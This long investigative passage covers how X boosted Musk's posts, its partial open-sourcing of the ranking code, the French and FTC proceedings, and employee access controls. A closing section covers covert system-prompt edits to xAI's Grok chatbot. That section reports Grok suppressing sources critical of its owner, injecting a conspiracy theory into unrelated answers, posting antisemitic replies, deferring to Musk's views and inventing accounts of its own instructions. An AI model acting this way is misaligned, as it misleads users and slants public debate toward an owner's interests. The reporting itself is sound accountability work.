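Comparing views with retweets can help show whether the platform boosted Musk's posts or people became more interested in them. Views should rise faster than retweets if the platform shows posts to people who don't care about them, while retweets should rise at least as fast as views if interest has grown. According to a summary that a reader quoted on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Musk's views rose 138% and his retweets rose 238%. If those numbers are right, each view produced about 42% more retweets than before, which fits a surge of interest better than an indiscriminate boost. This isn't decisive, because X could have been showing his posts specifically to people who agreed with him.

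The 2023 episode is much better supported than the July 2024 one. Insiders described the 2023 change and the reach data fits what they said, while for July 2024 there is only the data.

Experiments can provide stronger evidence than before-and-after comparisons. One, published in *Nature* in 2026, assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed over seven weeks in 2023. The algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets, according to Nature Asia (2026). The experiment is strong evidence of how the feed affected users' politics, but it did not test whether X favoured Musk. A feed can lean one way because somebody ordered it or because its model learned to promote posts that get reactions.

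### What X's published code can verify

The algorithm code that X released in January 2026 did not appear to include the weights that decide which posts come first, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*. Researchers told Engadget that the release offered little useful transparency (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). X's release of 13 August 2026 is roughly 10 to 15 times larger and includes the weights, the filters and the core ranking system, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

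Anyone can now check whether the published ranker contains a rule for a particular author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted review of the code, lists five adjustments that follow the weighted sum, none of them for a named account. One boosts authors with fewer than 1,000 followers, so it does not apply to Musk. An engineer told to add a "power user multiplier" would now have to either publish it or let the live code differ from the public version.

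But X could do the second. In July 2026 Musk promised to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the live system matches the published code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). That would be the right test. In August X described a different one, in which outside researchers with early access trained and ran the scoring model themselves (ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker*, 2026). This showed that the published program works, but not whether X's servers use it with the same settings.

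Some of what X left out could also contain a preference that someone reading the code would not find. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists the scoring model's trained numbers, the live server that finds candidate posts and several cutoffs that X blanked out. The model could have learned to predict strong reactions to one person's posts, which would raise their scores even though the formula's weights were the same for everyone. The server could put that person's posts into more people's candidate pools.

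The release includes a label called "FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY". Antipov explains that X puts a post with this label behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The public cannot see who at X may apply the label or whose posts have received it.

X's new "Under the Hood" page has a similar gap. It tells users in a trial group about labels that may have reduced the reach of their own posts. It doesn't tell them whether X has boosted Musk's posts, which was the complaint in February 2023.

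Published code also goes out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that platforms often adjust their weights, and that Twitter had already changed the published ones once, soon after the 2023 release. Engineers built the February 2023 boost in less than a day and had reduced it by the following afternoon. Even honest releases every few weeks could miss a change that brief.

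### The French investigation

Prosecutors can obtain records that X doesn't publish. The Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation in January 2025, after two members of parliament, the centrist Éric Bothorel and the Socialist Arthur Delaporte, reported X to the authorities. They alleged that bias in X's algorithms might have interfered in French politics, according to an AFP report carried by GZH, *Justiça francesa investiga Elon Musk em caso relacionado à rede social X* (2026).

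The prosecutor's office said the complaint concerned biased algorithms that may have distorted the operation of an automated data-processing system (Dnews' *Έλον Μασκ*). This wording comes from French law on computer crime and readily fits hacking. Applied to X, it raises the question of whether a company can unlawfully distort a system that it owns and is free to redesign, which no court has answered in this case.

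On 3 February 2026 police searched X's Paris office with help from Europol, the EU's police agency. By then the investigation also covered the conduct of Grok, X's chatbot. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), drawing on Deutsche Welle, listed the boosting of far-right content among the allegations. Prosecutors summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to hearings in April. The prosecutors said their "constructive approach" aimed to bring X into line with French law.

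The interview on 20 April was voluntary, and Musk didn't turn up. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge. The office asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In France this step makes someone an official suspect, but the judges may still drop the case. If the suspects ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that also places them under formal investigation.

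There have been two developments since, but no ruling. In early August the French press reported that magistrates were considering challenging X's legal status as a host, which shields it from responsibility for what users post. They might instead treat X as a co-author of users' offences, which could in theory lead to it being blocked in France. *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) presented this as unconfirmed. Then Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutor's cybercrime section, called for Musk to be placed under formal investigation in a book due out on 2 September, according to *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (Noude, 2026). If she was still calling for this in late August, the judges had presumably not done it yet.

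French prosecutors have not proved their allegations about X's algorithm in court. Bothorel said the investigation had shown that there were grounds to appoint an investigating judge, which is far short of proving the allegation. Musk denied the original accusations in July 2025 and called the investigation politically motivated. The case is about whether X skewed French political debate, not about Musk's Super Bowl tweet, and evidence that Twitter once boosted its owner's posts doesn't settle that question. If Platformer was right, the evidence does show that Twitter's engineers could change the feed overnight for Musk's benefit, and that they did so when he told them to.

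### Whether the engineers could have refused

According to Platformer, this was an owner-directed change. Musk controlled the company, demanded the result in person, and checked the work by tweeting while the engineers were on the line. Nobody exceeded their access, and the engineers did not have to hide from management, as a thief or rogue employee would have, because management had sent the message that woke everyone up.

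Two-person approval would not have stopped the change, because all of the roughly 80 people who worked on it answered to Musk.

Any of the engineers could in principle have refused, but they had reason to fear being fired. Musk had recently asked why his posts were getting fewer views, and one of Twitter's two remaining principal engineers told him that it was partly because people had become less interested in him. Musk fired the engineer, even though he hadn't refused an order. Over the Super Bowl weekend, Musk's deputies told the rest of the team that they would all lose their jobs if they didn't fix the problem.

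The threat was believable because about 75% of Twitter's staff had left since the takeover, according to *Elon Musk is hunting for the leaker who published Twitter’s source code* (Pringle, 2023). Each remaining engineer could also see that refusing alone would achieve nothing, as dozens of others could write the code. Refusing together might have worked, since Musk could hardly have run the site without any engineers. Staff elsewhere have refused an owner's request, but these engineers had only one night to organise, with their bosses watching.

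The engineers had options short of refusing. They could give Musk an honest diagnosis, and they seem to have tried, since they raised both the blocking and the possible fault. They could also have suggested a smaller boost at the start, though there is no record of whether anyone did. The factor came down only after users complained in public, and they complained because a factor of 1,000 was so clumsy that they noticed it. If the engineers had persuaded Musk to accept a factor of 3, hardly anyone would have noticed, and it might have stayed for years.

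With no other option left, some people told a journalist. One current employee told Platformer that Musk had complained of manipulation when he bought the company and now "manipulates the platform" himself. Mollman reported that Musk had been threatening since December to sue staff who leaked confidential information. Three days after Platformer's story appeared, Musk announced legal action against the person he blamed for it.

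## Access limits, logs, regulators and staff refusal

Two months before Twitter's engineers boosted Elon Musk's tweets, other employees limited one of his orders. He had told staff to give an outside writer unlimited access to the company's systems, and they could object that this would break a legal settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The internal checks that platforms normally rely on would have given them much weaker grounds for objecting.

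### Limiting who has access

If fewer people can use an admin tool, an outsider has fewer people to trick, but the number has to fall a long way before this helps much. Suppose that attackers phone everyone who can use the tool, and that each person has a 1% chance of giving away a login (an invented figure). The attackers' chance of success then depends on how many people have the tool and on whether they need a second person's login to approve the change:

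| People with the tool | Attackers need one login | Attackers need two logins |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 1.7% |

Twitter had more than 1,000 people with such tools in 2020, according to the New York regulator's report. With that many targets, a patient attacker can expect to fool about ten, so two-person approval hardly slows the attack. Real attackers would probably fool fewer, because staff who get a strange call may warn each other.

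Reducing the number of employees with access also reduces the number who could go rogue, roughly in proportion. It doesn't stop those who still have access, and they often need the most powerful tools.

An owner needs only one person with access and can give access to someone new, as Musk ordered in December 2022.

### Removing access when people leave

Closing a departing worker's account stops them from logging back in and stops a thief from using a login that nobody is watching. It didn't stop Bahtiyar Duysak, who deactivated Donald Trump's account on his last shift, before his access ended. A company can withdraw the riskiest permissions once someone gives notice, but it can't do this when someone leaves without warning.

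Twitter faced a harder version of this problem in autumn 2022, when it laid off staff quickly and many others resigned. A company can close the accounts of people it lays off before it tells them, but it can't do the same with people who quit, because they choose when to resign.

This measure makes things worse when the owner orders the change. An employee who refuses can immediately lose their access and job, and the owner can then ask someone else.

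### Requiring a second person

Two-person approval would probably have stopped Duysak, whether he acted on purpose or by mistake, because a colleague would have had to look at the name on the account.

A rule requiring a second person's approval fails if that person is careless or complicit, and it covers only the tool that contains it. If support agents need a colleague's approval to deactivate an account, an engineer with production access may still be able to change the same account directly in the database. Unless the company also restricts database access, the approval step mostly guards against its least technical staff.

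If a change needs two people's approval, an owner can order both to agree. The rule still means that a second employee knows about the order and could later testify about it. That isn't the case when the owner makes the change himself, as Reddit's Steve Huffman did.

### Keeping records

A log can deter rogue staff, though it can't stop a change as it happens. It can also help the company find out afterwards who did what, but only if it covers every route to the data and the people it records can't edit it. If an outsider uses an employee's stolen login, the log records the outsider's actions under the employee's name.

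A log of an owner's orders is of little use unless someone outside the company can demand to see it. The FTC can do this at X. Under X's current settlement, FTC staff can send the company written questions and document requests, which it must answer within 14 days under penalty of perjury, according to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026). They can also question employees under oath. X objects to these powers and compares them to a standing subpoena.

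### What the FTC ordered in 2011 and 2022

In March 2011, the FTC finalized its first settlement with Twitter, over the 2009 break-ins. The order barred the company for 20 years from misleading users about how well it protected their information.

Twitter also had to set up a security programme and make particular employees accountable for it. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2010), the programme had to address risks from inside and outside the company, including the alteration of users' information. The order's terms therefore covered rogue employees, but they required only safeguards "appropriate to Twitter's size and complexity", which left Twitter wide discretion over how many people should have access.

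In May 2022 the US government accused Twitter of violating that order. Users had given Twitter their phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and from 2013 to 2019 Twitter also used them to target advertising. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accept a new order, which runs until 2042, according to EPIC, a privacy group.

The main accusation behind Twitter's $150 million penalty was that its advertising systems had used user data for years as part of the ordinary business. Twitter says this was unintentional. People often cite the penalty as one for poor internal security, but no rogue employee was involved, and a limit on staff access would not have prevented the use of the data.

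The new order was nevertheless much more specific about access. The FTC says it requires Twitter to have policies and controls for every database of user information, every system that gives access to users' accounts, and anything that could help someone get into its internal network. According to X's petition, the order also allows only a small group of designated officers to make decisions about using and disclosing user information.

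### Zatko's disclosures and Twitter's reply

After the new settlement, Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, alleged in complaints to the authorities that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. He also claimed that every engineer had production access and that Twitter generally couldn't detect improper lookups, which would support the allegation if true.

Twitter replied that it had fired him for poor performance and that his account was inaccurate and lacked context. It told CNN that engineers and product staff could get access only with a specific business justification, and that changes to the live product had to meet review and record-keeping requirements.

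Twitter's reply is compatible with most of what Zatko said. He said engineers had to test their work on the live service. If so, they all had a business justification for access, and requiring one would have excluded hardly any of them. Code reviews also don't necessarily reveal that an engineer has looked up a phone number or edited a database entry by hand.

The engineer who later complained about "GodMode" also described wide access and missing logs. Twitter could have answered both claims by saying how many people had production access and which of their actions it logged.

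### "No limits at all"

In December 2022 Musk invited several writers to examine Twitter's internal communications about its past moderation decisions. They published the results as the "Twitter Files". In one message, Musk told a subordinate to give one of the writers, Bari Weiss, "full access to everything at Twitter", with "no limits at all". The Washington Post saw the message, according to Public Citizen's *Twitter’s Potential Violations of the FTC Consent Decree*. A former employee called the order "super unprecedented" and said Twitter's earlier policies would not have allowed it.

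The writers' tweets about their access alarmed the FTC, because full access could have included private messages and the real names behind anonymous accounts. The agency asked Twitter what access it had allowed and questioned former employees under oath. Its chair, Lina Khan, described the findings in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee on 21 February 2024.

Staff had begun to carry out Musk's order, according to the FTC's letter. They assigned the writer a company laptop and an internal account, and intended to give the account "elevated privileges" beyond those of an average employee. Longtime members of the information security team then stepped in because they were worried about exposing users' private information and violating the FTC's order. The outside writers had no direct access to Twitter's systems and instead worked with employees who used the systems for them.

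Khan concluded that Musk had told employees to do something that would have violated the order. Her account of what the staff did is fairly strong evidence, since it draws on sworn testimony and the company's own answers. The account also helped the company by showing that no violation had occurred, and an agency looking for an excuse to punish Musk would be very unlikely to invent that. Her legal conclusion is less certain because no court has ruled on it.

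#### The argument over the FTC's motives

Republicans on the House committee thought the FTC was using the order to harass Musk and the journalists. On 13 December 2022, the agency asked Twitter to identify every journalist with access to its internal files and explain who had approved the access and why. The day before, an FTC employee had written that the agency should find out more, both because Twitter might have given up its right to keep some documents confidential and "as a basic privacy/security access issue", according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Biden-Harris FTC Chair Lina Khan Weaponized Agency Against Elon Musk*.

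This email suggests the FTC had mixed motives. It had a good reason to ask who could see users' private messages, and it needed names to check the answer. Its need to know the purpose of the journalism was less obvious. Khan replied that Twitter had understood the question to cover only user data, that the FTC had accepted a limited answer, and that FTC staff had stopped asking once they learned about the safeguards.

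#### Why they could push back

The order let the security staff object on legal grounds. Musk had shown little patience with employees' opinions of his plans, but staff could now warn him that violating a federal order could cost his company money. The company had agreed to pay $150 million only seven months earlier. The order also required controls on the kind of systems he wanted to open, and anyone who helped him might later have to explain it under oath, as some former employees did.

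Staff also had an alternative to offer, and the writers still saw many of the internal documents Musk wanted them to see. Staff were limiting how they carried out an order, which is easier for an owner to accept than a flat refusal. Nobody knows what Musk would have done if staff had tried to stop the Twitter Files altogether.

The engineers who boosted Musk's tweets two months later had no comparable rule to cite, because the FTC's order didn't cover ranking. The cases also differed in other ways. Musk's deputies had threatened the engineers' jobs, and he probably cared more about his own audience than about how Weiss searched the files. But the lack of a rule must have made it harder for the engineers to object.

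The order didn't always work even where it applied. Twitter launched its paid subscription, Twitter Blue, that same autumn, and a former privacy and security expert at the company testified that the launch was too quick for the normal security and privacy review. Musk would have lost time and money by stopping the launch, whereas he lost very little by having an employee sit with a journalist.

The pushback also depended on which employees remained. Twitter's chief information security officer and chief compliance officer had resigned on 9 November 2022, and its chief privacy officer the next day. Khan wrote that nobody was left who was responsible for interpreting and changing data policies to comply with the order. The people who intervened in December were longtime employees, and if a few more had resigned, the team might have had nobody who knew what the order required.

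### X's attempt to end the order

In July 2023, X unsuccessfully asked a federal court to release it from the order. On 15 May 2026, it asked the FTC to set the order aside, or at least terminate it by the end of the year. X said that compliance had cost it close to $17 million and that it had answered more than 200 of the agency's demand letters since Musk bought the company.

X argues that the company the FTC punished no longer exists. Musk replaced its leadership, and the people responsible for the advertising failure have left. That is a reasonable point about the advertising but a weaker one about access, because the order that worried the security team in December 2022 came from Musk, who still controls X.

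X also says that it has not committed "any violation—or near violation" of the order. Check My Ads (2026), writing for a coalition that opposes the petition, disputed this, citing Khan's letter. If the letter is accurate, Musk's instruction was a near violation on any ordinary reading.

The best evidence in X's favour is an outside assessment by FTI Consulting, which the FTC had approved for the job. FTI interviewed staff and tested X's controls, and according to X it found no material noncompliance. But the assessment covered May 2023 to May 2025, so it can't show what happened in Musk's first months. X has also blacked out parts of the petition that describe its programme, which makes the quotations hard to check.

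Zatko thought that auditors paid by the company would be too soft, while X complains that the FTC pushed an earlier assessor, Ernst & Young, to be too harsh. X cites testimony from David Roque, who worked on the assessment and said he felt the agency was trying to influence the outcome before the work had started. If he was right, the process had a serious fault, because an assessment is unreliable if either side can choose the result.

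The basis for the 2022 penalty is also disputed. California courts dismissed a private lawsuit over the same advertising practice, and an appeal court held that Twitter's privacy policy had disclosed it. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review the case on the narrower question of whether the plaintiff was entitled to sue. The appeal court's ruling helps X, though it concerned state law and did not decide the FTC's claim.

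X adds that European, Indian, Brazilian and Californian privacy laws already require much of what the FTC order does. If so, an employee could still object on legal grounds to an instruction like the one about Weiss. But without the order, the FTC could no longer demand answers within two weeks, and people in San Francisco may take a warning about a foreign regulator less seriously.

#### Where the petition stands

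The FTC took public comments until 2 July 2026 and said its commissioners would then vote, according to EIN Presswire's *FTC Seeks Comment on X Corp. Petition to Set Aside or Modify* (2026). MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026) reported that twelve states led by Iowa support X, while privacy groups oppose it. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that ending the order would look like a politically motivated pardon. On 22 July, senators were still urging the FTC to refuse, in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026).

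There seems to have been no decision since, so the 2022 order remains in force. There is also no sign that the FTC has penalised X under it in 2025 or 2026.

The FTC has already set aside its order against another company, Rytr, as a burden on AI innovation, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. This gives X some reason for hope, because it makes a similar argument based on being in the same corporate family as xAI. But the FTC also set aside the Rytr order because violations had not been properly pleaded, so the decision may not help X much.

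In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court rejected the legal restriction on the president's power to remove FTC commissioners. Commissioner Mark Meador said the ruling effectively ended the agency's traditional claim to independence (Keith, 2026, *FTC’s Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*). An employee who cites an FTC order to a politically connected owner is now relying on an agency whose members the president can dismiss.

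### Failed, never built or removed

Only the first of the FTC's 2011, 2022 and 2024 documents was mainly about weak controls on administrative access. The 2022 document was about advertising, and the 2024 one described employees successfully protecting users' data. The evidence that Twitter's access controls stayed weak comes more from the 2017 deactivation, the 2020 hack and the two whistleblowers than from these documents.

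Twitter probably never built controls on engineers' access to its production system. It couldn't remove that access without the test environment Zatko had wanted, and it doesn't seem to have had logs good enough to show what engineers did with it.

Twitter built controls for its support tools, but they were too loose. In 2009, almost every employee had administrative control. By 2020, the company was much larger and a much smaller share of employees had that control. This was progress, but it still left more than enough people for attackers to target by phone. Twitter didn't have two-person approval for prominent accounts in 2017 and has never said clearly whether it added it later.

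The clearest example of a removed safeguard is X's loss of the staff who were supposed to make it follow its own rules. Executives resigned in November 2022, and Roque testified that "the entire internal audit team" and the compliance staff had also gone. X says it has since rebuilt its privacy and security programme with new people. An assessment of the company's controls cannot show whether those people would limit an order from Musk.

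## Unannounced changes to the Grok chatbot

The replies of xAI's chatbot Grok on X changed suddenly four times in 2025, causing a scandal each time. xAI blamed an employee for the first two cases and old code for the third, and Musk blamed users for the fourth. Outsiders can check only parts of these explanations.

### How one instruction changes every reply

When someone asks Grok a question, xAI's software combines the system prompt (xAI's standing instructions), often some posts or search results, and the question into a single text. The language model then writes a reply based on all of that text. The software includes the system prompt every time, so one edit to it affects every reply.

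Suppose a cookery website gives its AI assistant the instruction "Answer briefly and politely." A user asks how long to boil an egg, and the assistant replies, "About six minutes for a soft yolk." An employee who dislikes the city's tram plan then adds "Tell users that the tram is a waste of money" to the instruction. The next person who asks about eggs reads, "About six minutes for a soft yolk. You should also know that the tram is a waste of money."

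Users would quickly complain. But if the employee had written "If a user asks about the tram, say that it is a waste of money", only people who asked about the tram would have seen a difference, and few of them would have suspected an employee. So the publicly known cases are probably the clumsy ones.

It's hard to predict which topics an instruction will affect. A model told to treat official crime figures as unreliable may start treating official vaccine figures the same way. In PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, said that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond.

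Staff can also change the software that assembles the text, or train the model further, which alters its replies even if its instructions stay the same. Someone who reads only the system prompt will not see either change.

People other than the user who asked a question can read Grok's reply on X. By spring 2025, users were asking Grok to settle their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, so a change to how it replied could mislead everyone reading the thread.

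### February 2025: sources critical of Musk and Trump

In early 2025, news outlets reported that Grok had named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. Someone at xAI then told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". This instruction meant Grok could mislead users without stating anything false. It could accurately summarise the remaining sources, and users would not know which ones it had skipped.

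An X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the instruction, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. The instruction was easy to find because xAI let users see Grok's system prompt. By 23 February, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin had confirmed that the instruction was real (The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025)).

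Fortune (2025) reported that, according to Babuschkin, an employee who thought the change would help had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. Press reports call the episode brief, but xAI did not publish the time of the change, so nobody outside the company can say how long it lasted.

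If Babuschkin was right, the employee acted without approval, but may still have been trying to please Musk. An xAI employee would know without being told that Musk would dislike his own chatbot accusing him of spreading misinformation. The remark about OpenAI doesn't explain why a new employee could single-handedly change the answers every user received. xAI never named the employee or released any record of the change.

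Removing the instruction may not have restored the old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that Grok's replies on the subject remained softer afterwards. In tests in April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the system prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as further training, but Grok may also have been finding different sources by then. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for more openness about controls beyond the system prompt.

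### May 2025: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on Wednesday 14 May, someone changed the instructions for the version of Grok that replies on X. (xAI wrote "PST", but California was on daylight time, so the time may be an hour off.) Grok began to raise claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times the streaming service HBO had changed its name, and another about a baseball player's salary.

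Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the replies, according to The Decoder. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, then tested Grok herself. She sent it a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and the answer was about attacks on white farmers, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025).

Golbeck concluded that someone had "hard-coded" the response, because chatbot answers usually vary and these kept making nearly identical points. She also thought the person had made a mistake that caused the topic to come up far more often than intended. If she was right about the mistake, this was a real case of the tram example, in which an instruction meant for one subject affects answers on all the others.

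The replies continued for "a few hours", according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), and X appears to have deleted them afterwards. On Thursday night, xAI announced that an "unauthorized modification" had broken its internal policies by directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This matches what Golbeck had worked out from the replies.

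The company also said that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It did not explain how. In February, Babuschkin had spoken as though the employee had only failed to ask, so xAI may have introduced the review process between the two cases, or it may have had a rule all along that its software did not enforce.

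xAI did not disclose who had made the change, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted. Nor did it say what had happened to the people involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

#### Whether the employee acted alone

Musk was born in South Africa and had repeatedly promoted the same claims. He was posting about them even more that week, because the Trump administration had just brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees. Musk himself would have had a motive for the change, as would an employee who agreed with him or wanted to impress him.

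Only xAI's description of the change as "unauthorized" suggests that nobody senior ordered it, and a company in this position would much rather blame an employee than its owner. The late hour and clumsiness of the change are not evidence against such an order, because the engineers who boosted Musk's tweets in 2023 got their orders at 2:36 a.m., and that boost was just as clumsy. xAI could have released the log entry with the name removed and explained how the employee got round the review. French prosecutors, whose investigation of X also covers Grok, may be able to ask for such records.

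Grok's statements about its instructions are no use as evidence, because a language model can make up an account of its instructions as easily as anything else. Grok generated several replies claiming that xAI had told it to treat "white genocide" as real, but when CNBC asked whether it was programmed to promote the idea, its answer was no.

On 15 May Grok also cast doubt on the accepted figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this could be a side effect of the unauthorised change, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. But the system prompt xAI published that day also told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". An approved instruction could therefore have caused the Holocaust reply, and xAI did not clarify whether the two were connected. By 21 May Grok was using mainstream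 academic sources to answer questions about the Holocaust.

### July 2025: antisemitic replies

Musk and xAI had been changing Grok fairly openly before the July case. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" after it said that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, and he promised a fix. On 4 July he announced that Grok had improved significantly. On 6 July xAI added new instructions to its public page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. One told Grok not to "shy away" from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*. Another told it to assume that viewpoints taken from the media were biased. On the morning of 8 July, Fortune (2025) reported that users had noticed a shift to the right.

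That day Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted many antisemitic replies. It repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025). It also published instructions for harming a user named Will Stancil. X stopped Grok's public replies that evening.

#### Three explanations in four days

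Grok's web version generated a denial that it had written "Heil Hitler" and then a claim that a troll had manipulated it, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants* (2025). Musk then wrote on Wednesday that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

Late on Friday xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code that prepares text for the bot. The Post Millennial, a conservative news site, quotes the statement at length in *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025). xAI had made the update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly brought back some old instructions and was active for 16 hours. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

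To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system in turn to see whether the problem went away. It blamed three instructions, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. In a thread full of hate speech, following these instructions meant joining in, although they would do little harm in a friendly thread.

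Musk was partly right, because users' posts did steer the replies. He left out that xAI had instructed Grok to follow those posts.

Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published system prompts. He had originally suspected the published lines about media bias and political incorrectness, a sensible guess from what xAI had released. The company may have suspected them too, because it deleted the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday night. A week later it restored an earlier prompt that permitted political incorrectness, and the press did not report another outbreak at the time. This somewhat supports xAI's claim that something else was the main cause.

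Ian Bicking, another programmer, thought it was credulous to blame a system prompt, since a small edit can't push other companies' models into Nazism (quoted in Willison's *13 posts tagged “xai”* (2026)). He added that even if the edit did unlock the behaviour, xAI must have been much less careful about safety than its competitors. His objection is a good one because the three lines are mild. xAI seems too generous to its own training when it says the model was not at fault.

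Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. on Monday would be about 3 p.m. on Tuesday, but Engadget timed Grok's last public reply at 5:43 p.m. The difference may not matter, because Grok answered only with images for a short time. More awkwardly for xAI, the company noticed the bad replies that morning and left the update running for hours.

xAI did not show who had written the old instructions, when they had last been in use, or what its tests had found. If its explanation is correct, nobody intended the result and this was an accident, though it came two days after a deliberate change in the same direction.

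#### Searching for Musk's opinion

Grok 4, a new model that xAI released on 9 July, sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about controversial subjects such as the war in Gaza. According to xAI, the model's reasoning was that it had no opinions of its own as an AI but was made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said.

xAI fixed this with a published instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. If the explanation is true, nobody had told Grok to consult its owner. A model can apparently come to favour its owner's views simply because it knows who owns it.

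### The New York Times test

The New York Times tested how xAI's changes to Grok's instructions affected its political answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that the test used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. Reporters sent the questions to Grok through xAI's API, along with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. They collected thousands of answers, which matters because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

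By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of 41 questions, mostly about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination (FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025)). At least 21 answers moved right and about 14 moved left, so the net shift to the right was perhaps seven questions. The Decoder's headline that xAI "systematically pushed" Grok to the right describes the aim better than the result.

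Some of Grok's answers changed a lot. When reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, the version from 16 May declined to answer without neutral statistics, while the version with the 6 July instructions associated the left with more violent incidents. On 8 July Grok said there were potentially infinite genders, but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff".

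The first update after the antisemitic replies moved Grok's answers sharply to the left, and xAI reversed the shift within days, according to Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*.

When a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk said he would "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer became "low fertility rates", one of his favourite causes, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). xAI need not have written an instruction about birth rates to get this result, because a general instruction to distrust the media could have made Grok less likely to name misinformation.

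The method isolates the effect of the system prompt well, since the reporters changed the prompt and presumably kept the same model. They also tried a business version without these editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral, so the public version's slant came largely from the prompt. But the method can't reproduce exactly what users saw on X. If the reporters relied on xAI's published prompts, they would also have missed the unpublished lines that xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies.

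Musk directed these changes as xAI's owner, and the company disclosed many of them. He publicly complained and promised a fix, and xAI published Grok's new instructions. The Times could rerun the old versions because they were available. But users who asked about political violence in July would not have known they might have got a different answer in May, unless they followed a page meant for programmers.

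### November 2025: praise for Musk

In mid-November users noticed that Grok kept ranking Musk above everyone else. It wrote that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Leonardo da Vinci, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Grok AI makes bizarre claims that Elon Musk is fitter* (2025). It also wrote that he would be a better film star than Tom Cruise. Many of these replies later disappeared.

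Musk wrote that "adversarial prompting" had manipulated Grok into saying "absurdly positive things" about him. Adversarial prompting means wording a question to get an answer that the developer tried to prevent. Some users surely did this for fun once the story had spread. But many of the questions were open-ended, according to The Daily Beast's *Musk makes his Hitler-loving chatbot praise him as a handsome genius* (2025). Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* noted that he didn't explain how straightforward questions could be adversarial.

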